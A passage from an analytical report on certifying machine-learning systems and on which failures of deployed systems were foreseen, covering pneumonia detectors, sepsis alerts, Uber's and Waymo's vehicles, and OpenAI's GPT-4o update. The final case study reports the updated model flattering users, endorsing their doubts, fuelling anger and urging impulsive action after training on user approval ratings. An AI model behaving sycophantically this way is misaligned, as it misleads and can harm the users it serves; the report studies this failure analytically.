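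Britain has considered a different legal route, the *special condition*, which is an extra requirement that a regulator sets when the normal certification rules do not cover a new technology. In the consultation document *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, the UK CAA finds the existing specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for machine learning. Once a regulator applies a special condition to a project, the applicant has to meet it.

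The industry is writing its own standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE, the two bodies responsible, planned to publish it in June 2026 (*ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first American ballot alone drew about 1,800 comments.

The August 2025 draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change after training. Developers would still have to do a conventional hazard assessment first, and they could not use the standard if a failure might fall into either of the two most severe classes. This restriction makes sense for a new technology, but it excludes the functions that would benefit most from a good list of failure modes.

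SAE International and EUROCAE also say that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This can be true only if the thresholds apply to the right cases. For the pneumonia models, even a separate threshold for asthmatic patients would not have helped, because the test data covered only patients in hospital.

### Cars and medical devices

Car makers work with several international standards, including ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that the intended function can cause without a malfunction, such as when a camera system fails to interpret an unusual scene. Borg and colleagues explain that developers who follow ISO 21448 test the hazardous scenarios they know about and then search for unknown ones. They add any they find to the known list and estimate how likely it is that others remain.

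ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. All three documents are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. A manufacturer can still use them to support its claim that a vehicle is safe.

US law requires manufacturers of medical devices to state each device's intended use. Liu and colleagues quote guidance in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks manufacturers to name the disease and describe the patients a device is for. Such a statement is a simple kind of operational design domain, and an accurate one for the pneumonia model would have excluded decisions about home treatment.

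Since 2022, American law has also allowed manufacturers to submit a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes how the manufacturer intends to modify a device, how it will develop and test each modification, and what risks the changes could bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA's advice on writing one, which it first finalised in December 2024, is not binding.

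EASA's summary of its framework, the slides on the draft aviation standard and the FDA's advice all call for evidence of performance and robustness but leave the method to the developer. None of them requires developers to train a model for an invariance. A developer could still write an invariance into a change control plan, for example by promising not to release an update to a chest X-ray model if painting out a chest drain changes more than a stated share of the model's answers. Once the FDA had authorised the plan, an update would have to pass that test before the developer could release it under the plan.

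## Observations of deployed systems: which failures had been foreseen

Once a system is in use, an investigator can compare its failures with the ones its developers had listed. For each failure, the investigator can check whether anyone had foreseen it and whether the developers had written a requirement or test for it. Almost any failure looks predictable in hindsight, so only documents and practices from before the event are good evidence that someone foresaw it.

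| Case | Foreseen? | In requirements or tests? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detectors for chest X-rays, 2018 | Only in general terms | Researchers tested for it before any clinical use | Accuracy often fell at other hospitals |
| Epic's first sepsis alert, 2021 | Not established | Not established | It missed two-thirds of cases in a large test |
| Uber's test car, 2018 | Yes, in staff training | Not in the design of the driving software | The car killed a pedestrian |
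| Waymo's driverless taxis, 2025 | Yes, in state law | The cars were meant to stop for school buses, but it is unclear what the tests covered | Cars passed stopped buses, even after a repair |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, 2025 | Yes, in internal discussions | In written guidelines, but not in the launch tests | OpenAI withdrew the update within days |

### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays and tested them on images from other hospitals. They used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of care providers in Indiana. No doctor used the networks on patients, so the study shows only what could have gone wrong in deployment. The table gives the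 AUCs.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at NIH and Mount Sinai each did significantly worse on X-rays from the other hospital than on X-rays from their own. Neither did significantly worse on X-rays from Indiana, but only 39 of those showed pneumonia, so the study could easily have missed a real drop.

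The network trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled images, far higher than on either hospital's images alone. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Nearly three-quarters of the pairs of ill and healthy patients that determine the pooled AUC therefore had an ill patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from NIH. A model can rank those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

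They then built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both Mount Sinai and NIH, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled images and 0.732 on Indiana images. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on pooled images but fell to 0.641 on Indiana images. This controlled experiment is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut.

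A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital, so painting out the token would not have solved the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network also distinguished emergency-department X-rays from ward X-rays without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

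Zech and colleagues noticed the reversed images only when they looked through the data by hand. They had expected differences between hospitals to matter, but had not foreseen this one. A developer using a causal graph could have marked the department as liable to change without knowing how its images differed.

### Two sepsis alerts

Epic, which supplies record systems to hospitals, offers a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Wong and colleagues tested the model's first version in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises the study and reports an AUC of 0.63. The model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis and 17% of those without it, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Those figures imply that in 1,000 hospital stays, about 66 patients would develop sepsis, and the model would flag 22 of them, miss 44 and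 raise about 160 false alarms.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across external evaluations.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* argues that the sepsis model had learned to detect doctors' suspicions. It reports a score of 87% overall, 63% using only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% using only data from before they ordered a blood culture. These scores are probably AUCs rather than shares of patients identified, as the article describes them, because it also reports that the model missed two-thirds of cases. If so, the model did little better than chance before clinicians ordered a blood culture, when a warning would have been most useful.

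Researchers had already described this general kind of failure in the pneumonia project and in Subbaswamy and Saria's 2018 work on prescribing habits. But the validation studies measured performance, so they don't show whether Epic's developers had considered the risk.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same fixed weights at every hospital, while each hospital's copy of the second learns from local data. This fix was reactive, and the inputs still include medication and procedures, which can reveal that a doctor already suspects sepsis.

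*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, but performance still varied a lot between institutions, and staff received many false alarms. These AUCs are not directly comparable with the first version's 0.63, because the hospitals and evaluation methods differed.

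The evidence on TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University, is more encouraging. A 2022 study by Adams and colleagues covered five hospitals and, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, more than 590,000 patient encounters. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

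*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* points out that clinicians were not randomly assigned to respond quickly or slowly. They may have responded faster on quiet wards, where patients also get better care in other ways, or to patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise and treat. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences between patients but could not adjust for unrecorded ones.

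The mortality study provides no evidence for crediting TREWS's result to that theory, although Saria worked on both TREWS and the surgery estimator. The study compared fast and slow responses to alerts from the same system, so the model's training was the same in both groups. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives much of the credit to the nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped design the system.

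Other work suggests that a sepsis score does not transfer automatically. When Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues (2022) tried to use TREWScore, an earlier score, in a new setting, they had difficulty matching the patients it covered, its inputs and its definition of septic shock (*Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock*).

### A test car that did not expect jaywalkers

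On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crossing. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

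The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It predicted where road users would go partly by assigning them goals, such as continuing along a lane, but it assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crossing. It could still have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian. Instead, it switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed. As a result, it repeatedly predicted that she would stay where she was.

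The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do because the company worried about false alarms. By design, it would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

Uber knew that pedestrians jaywalked. It used motorised dummies on a closed course to train the operators behind the wheel to look out for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Yet the NTSB wrote that the software's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

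Uber had in effect relied on the operator to handle this hazard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. The agency estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it could predict a pedestrian crossing anywhere and would keep an object's past positions when its label changed. The second change amounts to an invariance, since relabelling an object should not alter the record of where it has been. Uber achieved it by redesigning the software, which was more direct than adding a penalty during training. In Uber's own simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash.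 But engineers designed the changes with this crash in mind, so the simulation is weak evidence about other situations.

### Driverless taxis and school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to remain stopped. In 2025, Waymo's self-driving taxis repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo explained the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

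Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car moved off. The fix stopped the software from prioritizing getting out of the way over staying stopped.

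Each rule was reasonable, but the car applied the wrong one. The requirement can be written as an invariance: while a bus's stop signals are on, the decision to stay stopped must not depend on whether the software classifies the car as blocking someone. A tester could replay the same encounter with a stopped bus using different predictions about the surrounding traffic, and repeat the test for every software release.

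Waymo (2020) described a testing programme in which engineers staged encounters on a private track and used simulation to create hundreds of variations of each. The programme could have included stopped school buses, but the recall report does not state whether Waymo tested the August release on them. Waymo may have left them out, or included them without producing the conflict between the two rules.

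The problem's start date is also uncertain. Waymo's first known case was on 22 September 2025, but Education Week (2026) reported that schools in Atlanta had counted nine violations since May 2025. If any of them happened before the August release, that release cannot be the whole explanation.

Waymo installed the repair between 5 and 17 November 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, but the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month after the software changes. In December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It also tested its software with the district's buses, as Ekbatani (2026) reports in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, but by mid-January the district had counted 24 violations.

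At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Training the driving software to obey the invariance might not have helped, because a person had given the car false information. A hazard analysis that covered the commands passing between the car and its remote staff would have been more likely to find this failure.

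In November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The regulator said most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo reported that the repair was complete (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That may reflect real progress, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

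### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointing to the document's section on sycophancy the day before the withdrawal. OpenAI says its staff had also discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

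But none of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the favourable user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user data were a poor check for sycophancy because user approval was also part of the likely cause. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A trial that measured whether users liked the answers would tend to favour a model that had learned to please them.

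Chua and colleagues had published their consistency training method in 2024, so one way to train against sycophancy was already available. It might have made the model less likely to accept a wrong answer that the user suggested. It is less clear whether it would have stopped a model from fueling anger, because the anger may be the subject of the conversation, in which case a developer can't delete it to produce a clean prompt.

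In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training techniques and system prompts (its standing instructions to the model) to discourage sycophancy. Days later it said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and would block a launch over behaviour problems, even if the user data looked good. It also planned an optional early trial for users willing to give feedback. These commitments, made in May 2025, are not by themselves evidence that the new checks work.

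### What the records leave out

Failures that a developer prevents leave few traces. OpenAI's main reward signal had apparently been suppressing sycophancy through earlier updates, but the public learned of this only after the signal stopped working. If Uber's software had braked for the woman in Tempe, no accident report would have described the design choice that saved her. A collection of accidents therefore can't show how often a written requirement prevents harm.

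Reporting is also uneven. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman suspects that many incidents go unrecorded in places where school buses don't carry enforcement cameras. Even the recorded counts are hard to compare. Waymo's recall report lists 12 citations linked to the fault, while Topka, who directs defect investigations at NHTSA, referred to a letter documenting 19 incidents in Austin. An incident leads to a citation only if the police or another authority acts on it.

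Raw counts can't show whether Waymo's cars are better than human drivers at stopping for school buses, because the comparison also depends on how often each encounters a stopped bus. In the 12 January incident, five other vehicles passed the same bus.

Counting recalls would give a broader sample than a handful of famous cases, but the counts alone would not show which failures someone had foreseen. Waymo's recall form has spaces for the defect, the danger, the cause and the order of events, but none for whether the company had listed the failure beforehand or tested for it. Researchers would also need the developers' earlier hazard lists and test plans.

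Medical studies often don't measure the outcome that matters most. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, found that only three of 11 studies of sepsis alerts in emergency care looked at real clinical outcomes. In one of them, a randomised trial in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under standard care.

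Random assignment makes it much more likely that the alert caused this difference. But the trial compared having an alert with not having one, so it can't show whether a particular way of training the model helped. Deployed systems usually differ in many other respects too. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a hospital where TREWS replaced a pop-up warning based on fixed rules, which changed both the prediction method and the tool staff used. To isolate the effect of invariance training, a hospital group would have to run two versions of the same alert, one trained with the constraint and one without, and randomly assign wards to them.
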